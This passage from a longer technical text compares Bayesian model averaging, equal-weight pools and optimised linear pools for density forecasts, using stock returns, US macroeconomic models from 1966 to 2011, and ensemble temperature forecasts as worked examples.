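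f''(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\frac{p_1(y_t) - p_2(y_t)}{w\,p_1(y_t) + (1-w)\,p_2(y_t)}\right]^2 .$$

The second derivative is minus a sum of squares, so it is negative unless the two models gave the same density to every outcome. The score is therefore concave in the weight and has only one peak. The same holds for $n$ models. Standard software took 0.22 seconds to find the best weights for all six models.

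At $w = 1$, the first model has all the weight, and the slope of the score is the sum of $1 - p_2(y_t)/p_1(y_t)$. The second model belongs in the pool only if this slope is negative, which happens when the ratio $p_2/p_1$ averages more than 1. Moving some weight to the second model then raises the score.

Posterior odds depend on the average of $\log(p_2/p_1)$ instead. The logarithm damps large ratios, so the ratio can average more than 1 while its logarithm averages less than 0. In that case the posterior odds favor the first model, but the pool still gives the second model positive weight.

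The two methods still give different weights as the sample grows. One model's posterior probability goes to one, but if the process is stable, the optimal weights converge to the values that maximise the long-run average score. With two models, both optimal weights stay positive in the long run if $p_2/p_1$ and $p_1/p_2$ each average more than 1.

If the first model is true, however, $p_2/p_1$ has an expected value of 1, so the long-run slope at $w = 1$ is zero and, by concavity, the peak is there. The optimal pool and BMA then both end up putting all the weight on the true model.

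### A model for calm days and one for turbulent days

Suppose one model always forecasts N(0,1) for the day's return and another always forecasts N(0,4). The return is 0 on four days in five, which are calm, and either 3 or −3 on the fifth, which is turbulent. The first model's density at the outcome is twice the second's on calm days, but the second's is about 15 times the first's on turbulent days. Over 1,000 days, 200 of them turbulent, the total log scores are as follows.

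| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| N(0,1) alone | −1,818.9 |
| N(0,4) alone | −1,837.1 |
| BMA, starting from equal weights | −1,819.6 |
| Equal-weight pool | −1,638.1 |
| Optimal pool, with weights 0.66 and 0.34 | −1,622.4 |

The calm-day model leads by 18.1 in total log score, close to t-GARCH's lead over HMNM, so the turbulent-day model's posterior probability falls to about one in 76 million. The optimal pool gives the turbulent-day model a third of the weight. Compared with using the calm-day model alone, this lowers the log score by 0.19 on each calm day and raises it by 1.73 on each turbulent day. The equal-weight pool achieves most of the overall gain without estimating any weights.

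Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, construct a more lopsided case. The better model gives a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. The worse model covers that range but also puts a quarter of its probability on outcomes that almost never happen. After 100 observations, the worse model's BMA weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while its long-run weight in the optimal pool is 0.092. The pool's expected log score over 100 observations is −230.3, compared with −269.1 for the better model alone and −225.3 for the true distribution.

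### Which stock models earned weight

For the six stock models, the optimal pool puts a weight of 0.417 on t-GARCH, 0.319 on EGARCH, 0.264 on HMNM and zero on the other three. Its log score is −9,264.83, 52.7 higher than t-GARCH's. On a typical day, the pool gave the actual return a density about 0.7% higher than t-GARCH did. This gain is much smaller than in the calm-and-turbulent example, partly because most of these models already adjust their volatility from day to day.

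EGARCH's total score is 232 below t-GARCH's, so its posterior probability would be almost zero, yet it gets almost a third of the weight in the pool. SV scores 88 higher than EGARCH but gets no weight. A model gets weight by giving a high density on days when the rest of the pool gives a low one, and its total score does not measure how often it does so.

A model's weight also depends on which other models are available. SV gets no weight when paired with t-GARCH but 0.287 when paired with HMNM. The best pair, EGARCH and HMNM, leaves out the best single model and outscores it by 37.2.

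Removing one model from the pool can even reduce another's weight to zero. Geweke and Amisano show this with three models and four outcomes. Each entry below is the density that one model assigned to one outcome.

| Outcome | X | Y | Z | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

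The best weights are one third each, because the models' ups and downs then cancel exactly. If Z is no longer available, Y gets all the weight and X gets none, because X was useful for offsetting Z but swings in the same direction as Y, and by more.

### A model's weight is not its value

One way to measure a model's value to the pool is to remove it, choose new weights for the rest and see how far the log score falls. By this measure, the three models in the stock data rank in the opposite order to their weights.

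| Model | Weight in the optimal pool | Fall in log score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | 0.417 | 15.5 |
| EGARCH | 0.319 | 19.5 |
| HMNM | 0.264 | 31.3 |

The difference arises because the remaining models can partly replace the missing one. Without t-GARCH, a roughly even split between EGARCH and HMNM recovers most of the score. Without EGARCH, the related GARCH model enters the pool with a weight of 0.060. HMNM is the hardest to replace, so dropping it would lower the score the most, even though it has the smallest positive weight in the full pool.

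### Choosing the weights in real time

All these weights use returns up to 2005, so nobody could have used them to forecast in 1976. A fairer test is to recalculate the weights every day from past forecasts only. Geweke and Amisano's pool then scores −9,267.82, which is 3.0 below the version with hindsight and still 49.7 above t-GARCH. The weights changed a lot over time, and late in the period EGARCH's weight was still rising while t-GARCH's fell. These shifts lowered the score only slightly because it barely changes with the weights near its maximum.

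The flat peak also helps equal weights. A pool with one third on each of t-GARCH, EGARCH and HMNM scores −9,265.62, slightly better than the real-time optimal pool. But those three models were chosen from the six using the full record, so this comparison unfairly favors equal weights. Geweke and Amisano give no score for equal weights on all six. That score must lie between the average of the six models' scores, −9,634.9, and the optimal pool's −9,264.8, a range too wide to tell whether the equal-weight pool would beat t-GARCH.

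They give no score for BMA either, but its guarantee against the best model lets us calculate one to within 1.8 (the logarithm of 6). If BMA had started from equal weights and updated them on these forecasts, it would have scored between −9,319.3 and −9,317.5, about 50 below the real-time optimal pool. Sampling noise in the weights explains little of that gap. BMA would have ended up with almost all its weight on t-GARCH, the best single model over the period, and it would have lost because a mixture was better than any single model.

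Noise affects optimised weights more when the record is short. Wang and colleagues describe simulations and applications in which these weights did worse in small samples and became reliable only once the sample was large enough.

### BMA against equal weights on 42 models

Durham and Geweke (2014), in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False*, compare BMA with equal weights for forecasting S&P 500 returns on 4,596 trading days from January 1992 to March 2010. Of their 42 models, six estimate volatility from past daily returns, 18 from five-minute price changes in index futures, and 18 from the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. They fit the models by maximum likelihood, so their BMA weights approximate posterior probabilities. The scores below are relative to the weakest of the 42 models.

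| Forecast | Log score above the weakest model |
|---|---|
| Optimal pool, updated daily | 238.4 |
| Equal weight for each of the three groups | 233.9 |
| Equal weight for each of the 42 models | 231.0 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 206.9 |
| BMA, updated daily | 203.7 |

Here the equal-weight pool includes every model, so it can be built without hindsight. It beats BMA by 27.3 log points, or about 0.6% in density on a typical day. BMA finishes 3.2 below the best single model, within the guaranteed limit of 3.7 for 42 models. A forecaster who switched each day to the model with the best record so far would have done worse than BMA, scoring nearly 40 below equal weights.

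BMA's weights moved between values near zero and values near one. The options models had most of the weight in the early years and almost none after mid-2000. The models using five-minute data had most of it from about 2001, except from late 2007 to late 2008, when the daily-return models did. Durham and Geweke argue that such reversals undermine BMA's premise that one of the models is true. The optimal pool's weights on the three groups changed little after 2001.

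Here too, a model's weight in the optimal pool differs from its value to the pool. At the end of the period, the options models had 17% of the weight, but leaving them all out would have lowered the log score by only 0.5. The best single model had no weight, and the weakest had 9%. Durham and Geweke compare this to an investment portfolio, where an asset with a low average return can be worth holding if it does well when the others do badly.

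### When optimised weights gain nothing

In that study, the optimal pool beats equal weights by 7.3 over 18 years, and such a small advantage can easily disappear. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reuse two of the original models, EGARCH and t-GARCH. They choose parameters and weights using 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and test the forecasts on the 3,772 trading days from 2005 to 2019. The average log score is 3.3481 with equal weights and 3.3459 with optimised weights. The scores are positive because returns are written as fractions, which gives much higher densities than percentages. The total score is about 8 higher with equal weights, and a formal test finds no evidence that optimised weights forecast better (p = 0.83).

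In a third version, Frazier and colleagues choose the models' parameters and the weights together to maximise the pool's score, instead of fitting each model separately and then choosing weights. The average score rises to 3.3596, the total is about 43 higher than with equal weights, and the test strongly favours this version over the other two.

An example in Geweke and Amisano shows why joint fitting can help. Outcomes come from N(1,1) after a positive outcome and from N(−1,1) after a negative one. One model assumes a constant mean of at least 1, and the other a constant mean of at most −1. Each model needs a variance of 3 when fitted separately, because it has to account for all the outcomes, but a variance of only 1 when the two are fitted jointly, because it can then account for just the half drawn around its own mean. The expected log score per outcome is −1.97 for either model alone,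 −1.87 for the best pool of the separately fitted models and −1.76 for the jointly fitted mixture. Changing the pool's weights cannot close the gap between the last two scores, because the gap comes from the models' variances.

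## The US economy, 1966 to 2011: three models against their plain average

A quarterly economic series produces only four outcomes a year, so macroeconomists have far fewer forecasts to judge their models by than stock-market researchers do. They also usually need to forecast several series together. Amisano and Geweke, who also compared the six models of stock returns, faced both difficulties in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (2012), which applies BMA, equal weights and the optimal pool to 46 years of US data.

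### Three models and seven series

The models represent the three main families that central banks use for forecasting.

| Model | How it works | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | Three unobserved factors move 12 series together, and each series also has movements of its own | 99 |
| DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model | Households, firms and a central bank respond to seven kinds of shock, and prices and wages adjust slowly | 39 |
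| VAR (vector autoregression) | Each series depends on the past four quarters of all seven series | 231 |

The DSGE model is the Smets and Wouters model described earlier. All three models forecast the growth of real consumption, investment, GDP and wages, along with hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate, the interest rate US banks charge each other for overnight loans. The factor model also uses five other series, including stock returns and unemployment, but its score covers only the seven shared series.

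Each quarter's score is the log of the joint density that the forecast assigned to all seven outcomes, so one badly forecast series can sharply lower the score even if the other six were forecast well.

Linear pools, which include both BMA and equal weights, have a practical advantage when forecasts cover several series. Pooling the models' joint forecasts and then deriving the distribution for inflation gives the same result as pooling their inflation forecasts directly. Amisano and Geweke cite a 1981 theorem by the statistician K. J. McConway showing that, under mild conditions, only linear pools have this property.

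Amisano and Geweke first forecast the first quarter of 1966, using data from 1951 to 1965. They then add a quarter of data, re-estimate the models and forecast the next quarter, repeating this through the end of 2011 for a total of 184 forecasts. Scoring starts after 60 quarters of training, so vague priors are a less likely reason for a poor BMA score here, although a VAR with 231 parameters still relies on its prior at that point.

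Amisano and Geweke first chose between two versions of the VAR, one using growth rates for consumption, investment, GDP and wages, and the other using their levels. The growth-rate version scored 24.4 points higher over the full period, which implies posterior odds of more than 10 billion to one in its favor. Yet the best pool of the two gave the levels version a weight of 0.38 and scored almost 20 points higher than the growth-rate version alone. They kept only the growth-rate version for the main comparison.

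### Equal weights beat BMA by 48 points

The table gives total log scores for the 184 quarters, with each forecast's average shortfall from the equal-weight pool.

| Forecast | Total log score | Shortfall per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight pool | −1,036.72 | – |
| Optimal pool, updated quarterly | −1,043.41 | 0.04 |
| Factor model | −1,083.86 | 0.26 |
| BMA, updated quarterly | −1,084.96 | 0.26 |
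| DSGE model | −1,097.03 | 0.33 |
| VAR | −1,122.43 | 0.47 |

Equal weights beat BMA by 48.2 points, or 0.26 per quarter. Since $e^{0.26}$ is about 1.30, the equal-weight pool's density at the actual outcomes was about 30% higher than BMA's, as a geometric mean. On the daily stock returns that Durham and Geweke studied, the corresponding figure was only 0.6%.

BMA's score also provides a numerical check of its guarantee against the best model. With equal priors, its total should be the log of the average of the three models' marginal likelihoods:

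$$-1083.86 - \log 3 + \log\left(1 + e^{-13.17} + e^{-38.57}\right) = -1084.96 .$$

The exponents are the gaps between the factor model and the other two. They are so large that the last term is about 0.000002. BMA therefore trails the best model by log 3, or 1.10, which is almost exactly the most the guarantee allows.

Of the 48.2 points by which BMA trailed the equal-weight pool, only 1.1 came from not knowing in 1966 which model would turn out best. The other 47.1 are the gap between the best single model and the pool, so even a forecaster who had known the best model from the start and used it alone would have trailed the pool by nearly as much as BMA did.

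The main finding stayed the same in other versions of the research. In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano used forecasts up to the third quarter of 2010, and equal weights beat the factor model by about 54 points. The April 2012 draft, which supplies the scores in the table, puts the pool's average gain in density over the three individual models at 41.9%, as does *Prediction using several macroeconomic models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2013). The journal version (Amisano and Geweke, 2017) again recommends the equal-weight pool.

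### How a 7% advantage became near certainty

The factor model's lead over the DSGE model was 13.17 points, or 0.07 per quarter. In a typical quarter, the factor model gave the outcome about 7% more density. But BMA adds up these small advantages, so if one of the two models had to be true, the odds in favour of the factor model would be $e^{13.17}$, or about 524,000, to one.

The weights became lopsided long before 2011. The combined weight of the DSGE model and the VAR fell below 0.1 in the last quarter of 1971 and below 0.01 one quarter later. It never rose above 0.0035 again. (In the text of the draft, Amisano and Geweke name the factor and DSGE models as the two that lost their weight. Their own table of weights shows the factor model winning, as does the earlier paper.)

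After six years of forecasts, BMA was relying on one model, even though it is supposed to guard against the overconfidence of doing so.

The odds would be a sound guide if one of the models were true, but Amisano and Geweke find strong evidence that none of them is. They convert each model's PIT values into numbers that, if the model were right, would follow a standard normal distribution and be unrelated from one quarter to the next. They then test for both properties together. Of the 21 tests, one for each of the three models on each of the seven series, 19 reject the model at the 5% level. The exceptions are the factor model and the VAR, both for hours worked. The tests treat the parameters as known, so they reject a correct model somewhat too often, but some of the test statistics are far above the threshold. For the federal funds rate, they are 979, 1,657 and 4,179, when about 16 would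 be enough to reject.

The main problem was that extreme outcomes happened more often than the models' forecasts implied. The standard deviation of the federal funds rate almost quadrupled from 1951–65 to 1966–84, so forecasts from models trained on the earlier period were far too narrow for the swings that followed.

### The models failed in different quarters

A mixture of wrong models can beat the best of them if they go wrong at different times. At first glance, these three go wrong at the same times. Their quarterly scores have correlations above 0.9, largely because all three gave low densities to the same severe shocks.

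However, some of those densities were much lower than others. Amisano and Geweke pick out the 12 quarters with the lowest average score across the models. In many of them, one model, usually the factor model, did much better than the other two. The main exception was the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, when the DSGE model did best.

In those quarters, the equal-weight pool could score no more than 1.10 points (log 3) below the best model, but a badly wrong model could score far lower.

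Amisano and Geweke also rank all 184 quarters by the models' average score. Over the 50 worst quarters, the factor model scored about as well as the equal-weight pool, so nearly all of its 47-point deficit must come from the other 134. The VAR's whole deficit, by contrast, comes from the 50 worst quarters, and it beat the pool over the rest.

This helps explain where BMA lost. The models differed most in the worst quarters, so those quarters, which favoured the factor model, had a large influence on the posterior odds. BMA then relied on that model through decades of ordinary quarters, when the VAR usually forecast better. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which BMA chose the calm-day model and forecast poorly on turbulent days.

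Equal weights did better in both recessions and expansions, which fits this explanation. Amisano and Geweke (2011), in *Prediction with Macroeconomic Models*, report that BMA gave outcomes 84% as much density as the equal-weight pool during recessions and 71% as much during expansions.

The two lower-scoring models together scored higher than the best model alone. Removing the factor model from the equal-weight pool lowered the pool's score by 32.1 points to about −1,068.8, which was still 15 points above the factor model and 16 above BMA. Removing only the DSGE model lowered the full pool's score by 12.1 points, and removing only the VAR lowered it by 12.6, even though the VAR had the lowest score of the three.

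### Uncertainty about parameters and models

Amisano and Geweke also study the overconfidence that comes from using a single estimate of each model's parameters. They compare forecasts based on the most probable parameter values with forecasts that average over the whole posterior distribution. Averaging over the posterior raised the density given to the outcomes by 50.4%, slightly more than pooling did.

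| Model | Gain in log score from averaging over parameters |
|---|---|
| DSGE model | 31.2 |
| Factor model | 51.2 |
| VAR | 143.0 |

The gain from averaging over parameter values increases with the number of parameters, because a single estimate then ignores more uncertainty. Most of the gain comes from unusual quarters, when the wider forecasts gave more density to extreme outcomes. In the 2011 results for the last quarter of 1980, the VAR with a single estimate of its parameters gave the outcome only 0.000004% of the density that the averaged version gave. That quarter accounts for about 17 points of the gain.

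Wider forecast densities score worse in calm times. Between 1985 and 2007, the single-estimate versions of the DSGE model and the VAR outscored the averaged versions by 2.7 and 7.9 points, respectively.

Depending on the series, parameter uncertainty accounts for about 5% or 6% of the equal-weight pool's forecast variance, and disagreement between the models' means accounts for another 4% to 7%. Correcting for having only three models raises the share from disagreement to between 6% and 10%. BMA put all its weight on the factor model, so its forecast included that model's parameter uncertainty but nothing for disagreement between the models.

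### Diversification and rebalancing

Amisano and Geweke compare pooling to diversifying an investment portfolio, though they note that the mathematics is not identical. A sensible investor holds several assets even when one clearly has the highest average return, and gets most of the benefit without finding the ideal proportions. In their analogy, the factor model is like an asset that moves against the market. Measured relative to the pool, its quarterly scores have correlations of −0.50 with the DSGE model's and −0.31 with the VAR's, while the scores of those two models have a correlation of 0.27 with each other.

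In Durham and Geweke's portfolio comparison, the rule against negative weights corresponds to a ban on short positions (bets against an asset). The log score corresponds to an investor's aversion to risk, because a drop to a very low density lowers the score by more than an equally large increase in density would raise it.

The comparison also gives an intuitive picture of BMA. Let $R_{it}$ be the value at the end of quarter $t$ of one dollar invested in asset $i$ at the start. Suppose two investors each begin with one dollar, split equally among $n$ assets. The first never trades, and the second restores the equal split every quarter. After $T$ quarters, their wealth is

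$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{t=1}^{T} R_{it} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{it} .$$

If we replace each return with model $i$'s density at the outcome, the log of the first expression is BMA's total score and the log of the second is the equal-weight pool's. BMA's weights are then the share of the first investor's wealth in each asset. They shift towards the asset that has grown most, until the portfolio is hardly diversified.

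For example, suppose one asset doubles and then halves, while another halves and then doubles. After two quarters, the investor who never trades is back to one dollar, while the one who rebalances gains 25% each quarter and has $1.56. But if the first asset doubles in both quarters and the second halves in both, the investor who never trades has $2.13 and the one who rebalances still has $1.56. Rebalancing therefore earns more than not trading when the assets take turns doing well, but less when one is consistently better.

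### Why re-estimated weights did worse than fixed ones

The best fixed weights for the whole period, chosen with all 184 outcomes known, were 0.318 on the factor model, 0.304 on the DSGE model and 0.378 on the VAR. They score −1,036.58, only 0.14 points above equal weights, so estimating fixed weights could have added almost nothing to the score.

The optimal pool updated each quarter scored 6.8 points below those hindsight weights and 6.7 below equal weights. The score is nearly flat around its maximum but falls much faster when a weight gets close to zero, and weights estimated from a short record are often that small. After one quarter, for example, the optimal pool puts all its weight on the model that gave the highest density to that quarter's outcome.

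In the version of the study that ends in 2010, the weights swung rapidly for about the first 12 quarters before settling. Noisy early weights probably explain part of the loss, since 3.9 of the 6.7 points came before 1985. The VAR's poor early record also lowered its real-time weight, which averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 in the best fixed pool.

Estimation error of this kind can explain why the optimal pool did slightly worse than equal weights, but not why BMA did much worse. BMA's weights were stable for nearly 40 years, with essentially all the weight on one model.

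### Three periods, three best models

Amisano and Geweke divide the data at the start of 1985 and the end of 2007. The middle period is the "great moderation", when most of the series became much less volatile. The standard deviation of GDP growth, for instance, fell from 1.09 to 0.53. Volatility rose again with the financial crisis.

BMA and the updated optimal pool restart from equal weights at the beginning of each period. The second BMA row in the table shows what BMA would have scored without a restart, calculated from the models' totals.

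| Forecast | 1966–1984 (76 quarters) | 1985–2007 (92 quarters) | 2008–2011 (16 quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | −540.66 | −437.97 | −105.23 |
| DSGE model | −559.74 | −436.55 | −100.75 |
| VAR | −609.05 | −410.87 | −102.50 |
| Equal-weight pool | −526.06 | −411.36 | −99.30 |
| Optimal pool, restarted | −529.97 | −407.58 | −104.73 |
| BMA, restarted | −541.75 | −411.97 | −101.68 |
| BMA, running since 1966 | −541.75 | −437.97 | −105.23 |
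| Best fixed weights for the period, in hindsight | −523.66 | −402.62 | −99.11 |

Each period has a different best model. From 1985 to 2007, the VAR was far ahead of the other two, which is when BMA should do well. The restarted version of BMA quickly shifted its weight to the VAR and finished only 0.6 points below equal weights. Equal weights finished 0.5 points below the VAR because two thirds of their weight was on much weaker models.

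The updated optimal pool scored highest in this period, 3.8 points ahead of equal weights and 4.4 ahead of BMA. Its average weight on the VAR was 0.94, almost the same as BMA's 0.95, but it still beat the VAR alone. This is probably because a small weight on the factor model helped, even though that model scored 27 points lower than the VAR. With weights chosen in hindsight, 0.89 on the VAR and 0.11 on the factor model, a pool would have scored 8.3 points above the VAR.

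The near-tie between BMA and equal weights depends on the restart. A forecaster who had used BMA since 1966 would have entered 1985 with a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-30}$ on the VAR, because the VAR was 68 points behind the factor model. The VAR made up only 27 of those points over the next 23 years, so BMA would have stayed with the factor model and finished 26.6 points below equal weights. BMA also matched the factor model over 1985–2007 in the 2011 results, which do not restart BMA. Both gave outcomes 72.9% as much density as the equal-weight pool.

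Of BMA's total deficit of 48.2 points, about 15.7 arose before 1985, 26.6 between 1985 and 2007, and 5.9 afterwards. More than half of the deficit came in the calmest period and resulted from weights that BMA had settled on in a more volatile period.

The last period has only 16 quarters, too few to learn much about the models, but it shows how badly optimised weights can do with little data. The restarted optimal pool finished 5.4 points below equal weights and 3.1 below restarted BMA.

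Equal weights were within 0.14 points of the best single set of weights for all 46 years, but the best weights changed over time. The best weight on the VAR was 0.13 in the first period, 0.89 in the second and 0.30 in the third. Changing to the best weights at the start of each period would have gained 11.3 points over equal weights. Nobody could have known those weights in advance, but a method able to follow such changes could have improved on equal weights.

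### How far the result carries over

Equal weights did well partly because none of the three models was hopeless. Amisano and Geweke suggest that the strong result may reflect the use of models that had already worked well in practice. Suppose a fourth model had given every outcome a density of almost zero. Including it would have cut the equal-weight pool's density by 25%, lowering its score by 0.29 points per quarter and 53 points overall, more than its entire lead over BMA. BMA would have lost only 0.29 points in total, because the useless model's weight would have fallen close to zero almost immediately.

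The choice of VAR had a smaller effect. Amisano and Geweke report that replacing the growth-rate VAR with the levels VAR made the three-model pools modestly worse, and that including both made them slightly better.

Amisano and Geweke also used the versions of the data available in February 2012 throughout. Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP for years, so a forecast for 1975 relies on figures that nobody had in 1975. All the methods share this advantage, and Amisano and Geweke doubt that using the original figures would overturn their main findings.

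Their scores cover only one-quarter-ahead forecasts of all seven series jointly, so they don't show whether equal weights would also have beaten BMA for inflation alone, or for growth over the next year. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, provide some evidence on a longer horizon. They combined two DSGE models to forecast average output growth and inflation over four quarters. The forecasts were made between 1992 and 2011, each using the figures available at the time. BMA and the optimal pool with constant weights both did worse than equal weights.

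## Temperature forecasts: weights fitted on 40 days, and averages that are too wide

Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but weather centres keep changing their models, so old errors soon stop being a guide to new ones. Forecasters therefore often discard all but the last few weeks of data. Ensemble BMA learns its weights from these short records. It chooses the weights that give the mixture the best score, so unlike BMA on the US macroeconomic data, it has no built-in tendency to settle on one model. Its weights can still be badly wrong, because a few weeks of data are not enough to estimate many weights reliably. Temperature forecasts also show that averaging calibrated distributions produces a distribution that is too wide, whatever the weights.

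### How ensemble BMA fits its weights

Weather ensembles are usually too narrow. The forecasts from five runs divide the temperature scale into six intervals, four of them between the lowest and highest forecasts. If the observed temperature behaved like one more run, it would fall in each interval equally often, and so within the ensemble's range two thirds of the time. In the Pacific Northwest data of Raftery and colleagues, it fell within the range 29% of the time. In one forecast for Packwood, the five runs ranged from about 11 to 18.5 °C, and the observed temperature was about 19.5 °C.

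Ensemble BMA first corrects each member's bias by regressing past outcomes on that member's past forecasts. The fitted intercept and slope turn member $k$'s raw forecast for occasion $t$ into a corrected forecast, $f_{kt}$. BMA then centres a normal distribution, called a kernel, on each corrected forecast, using the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, for every kernel. Finally, it chooses $\sigma$ and the weights $w_k$ together to maximise the likelihood of the training data.

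No formula gives the best values directly, so Raftery and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It would be easy to set the weights if we knew which member was best on each occasion, since each member's weight would be its share of the wins. EM replaces the unknown wins with probabilities. Write $g_k(y_t)$ for the density of member $k$'s kernel at the outcome. Starting from a guess, such as equal weights, the E step calculates the probability that member $k$ was the best on occasion $t$:

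$$z_{kt} = \frac{w_k\, g_k(y_t)}{\sum_i w_i\, g_i(y_t)} .$$

The M step uses these probabilities to update the weights and the spread over the $n$ training cases:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_{kt}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sum_k z_{kt}\,(y_t - f_{kt})^2 .$$

Suppose two members forecast 10 and 14 degrees, $\sigma$ is 2, the weights are equal and the outcome is 11. The E step gives the 10-degree member a probability of 0.73 and the other 0.27. Averaging these probabilities over all the training cases gives the new weights. The algorithm repeats both steps until the changes become very small. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but the algorithm can settle on a local peak. Raftery and colleagues then adjust $\sigma$ to give the best CRPS on the training data.

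Combining the two formulas for the weights shows what happens in each round:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{g_k(y_t)}{\sum_i w_i\, g_i(y_t)} .$$

Each round multiplies a member's weight by the average ratio of its density to the mixture's. A member with an average ratio of 0.95 loses 5% of its weight in that round, and would lose over 90% within 50 rounds if the ratio stayed the same. Small differences in the training record can therefore push a weight almost to zero if the algorithm runs long enough. Stopping early leaves the weights closer to their starting values.

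Raftery and colleagues tried training periods of 10 to 60 days and chose 25, because longer periods barely improved the forecasts. But they pooled the data from stations across the region, so each day supplied many training cases. Their weights varied relatively little over time.

### Sixteen members and 40 days in Canada

Canada's weather service tried the method with much less data per weight. In *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007) applied it to a 16-member ensemble with eight versions each of two weather models. They forecast temperature at 21 stations, one to ten days ahead, for a year from September 2003. They fitted the weights separately for each station and forecast horizon to capture local effects, so a 40-day training period gave at most 40 outcomes for estimating 16 weights and a spread.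 They tried periods of 25 to 80 days and found that 25 was too short, about 40 worked well, and longer periods changed accuracy little.

The fitted weights were very uneven. Of roughly 120,000 weights, as many as 75% were small, while about 500 were close to one. In a typical forecast for Edmonton, only three of the 16 members had significant weight. The members with the most weight also changed quickly, even though each daily update replaced only one of the 40 training cases. At Montreal, most of one member's weight shifted to another within a few days. But when Wilson and colleagues averaged the weights over all stations and the whole year, the averages were about equal across members.

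Wilson and colleagues attributed the small weights mainly to correlation between the members, as in the Packwood forecast. They compared relying on so few members to a forecaster picking a "model of the day". They also suspected overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data as well as the signal) and tested for it by stopping the EM algorithm earlier. This made the weights more even and improved the CRPS on new forecasts by about 0.05 °C, which they considered insignificant.

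Correcting each member's average error improved the forecasts, lowering the CRPS by about 0.2 °C, and ensemble BMA lowered it by another 0.2 °C. To test whether the weights helped, Wilson and colleagues built a simpler forecast, a single normal distribution centred on the plain average of the corrected members. Its standard deviation was the typical error of that average over the training period. This forecast had almost the same CRPS as ensemble BMA, so most of the second 0.2 °C improvement probably came from giving the forecast a realistic width, which doesn't require unequal weights.

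Ensemble BMA produced 90% intervals that were 20–25% narrower than those of the simple forecast, and Wilson and colleagues regard this as its main advantage. But narrower intervals are better only if they still contain 90% of outcomes, and Wilson and colleagues' calibration checks showed that the ensemble BMA distributions remained slightly too narrow on new data.

The weights were more useful when one member was clearly better. Wilson and colleagues added two forecasts to the ensemble: an unperturbed control run and a run of the higher-resolution global model. At short horizons, the global model received by far the largest average weight. Adding these forecasts improved ensemble BMA's CRPS by up to 0.1 °C, with the largest gain at four days. It hardly changed the simple forecast, which could not give the better model more weight.

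### Fourteen members with equal claims

Hamill (2007), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*, questioned why the Canadian weights should discard most of the ensemble's members one day and bring them back soon after. Nobody knew the right weights for the Canadian data, so he used an ensemble whose right weights he knew.

Hamill used past forecasts from a single US weather model, run every day since 1979 from slightly different starting conditions. He removed the unperturbed control run, which was slightly more accurate than the rest. The remaining 14 runs differed only in the disturbances added to their starting conditions, so none was consistently more accurate than the others and the right weight for each was 1/14. He made 8,355 four-day-ahead forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km above a point near Montreal.

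He fitted ensemble BMA once on the previous 40 days and once on about 2,000 cases from 22 other years, using the 91 days around the same date in each year. For each training set, he compared fitted weights with equal weights. The table gives skill relative to climatology.

| Training data | CRPSS with equal weights | CRPSS with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 40 days | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 22 years | 0.41 | 0.41 |

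With 40 days of training data, fitting the weights raised the CRPS by about 5% compared with equal weights. This lowered skill by 0.03, as much as the equal-weight version gained from training on 22 years of data instead of 40 days. Both versions estimated the bias correction and the kernel width, so the loss came from fitting the weights.

Hamill explained the loss by comparing the average log likelihood of the training data with that of forecasts held back for validation. With 40 days of training, running the EM algorithm closer to convergence made the weights more unequal and raised the training likelihood, but lowered the validation likelihood. With 22 years of training, the weights stayed nearly equal and the validation likelihood hardly changed.

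Hamill agreed with Wilson and colleagues that correlated errors played a part, but he disagreed about the implications. If two members are near-duplicates, any split of their weight gives almost the same forecast, so equal weights do no harm. But 40 days give a poor estimate of the correlation, so the algorithm can drop a member that would have added new information.

He suggested weights inversely proportional to each member's mean squared error, which ignore the correlations. For the Packwood forecast, that rule would give the five members weights of 0.22, 0.21, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17, compared with ensemble BMA's 0.38, 0.27, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.08. The members differed little in accuracy, so most of the unevenness in ensemble BMA's weights came from correlation and chance.

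Hamill's test measures only the harm done by fitting weights, because equal weights were correct by construction and fitting could not improve on them. Raftery and colleagues had already recommended equal weights for interchangeable members, as had Wilson and colleagues. The Canadian members were different versions of two models, so giving some more weight than others may have been justified. The improvement from stopping the algorithm early suggests that the Canadian weights were also overfitted, but less harmfully than in Hamill's test.

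*Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members* (Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting, 2010) reports that the Canadian team's published reply set out how to make the weights and bias corrections equal for interchangeable members. Fraley and colleagues also tested dropping that constraint when data are plentiful. They combined eight distinct members with 80 interchangeable ones and trained on 30 days of data pooled over hundreds of stations, which gave about 14,000 training cases. The 80 separately fitted weights were noisy, but their total was nearly the same as under the constraint, and the CRPS was essentially unchanged.

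### The cost of each fitted weight

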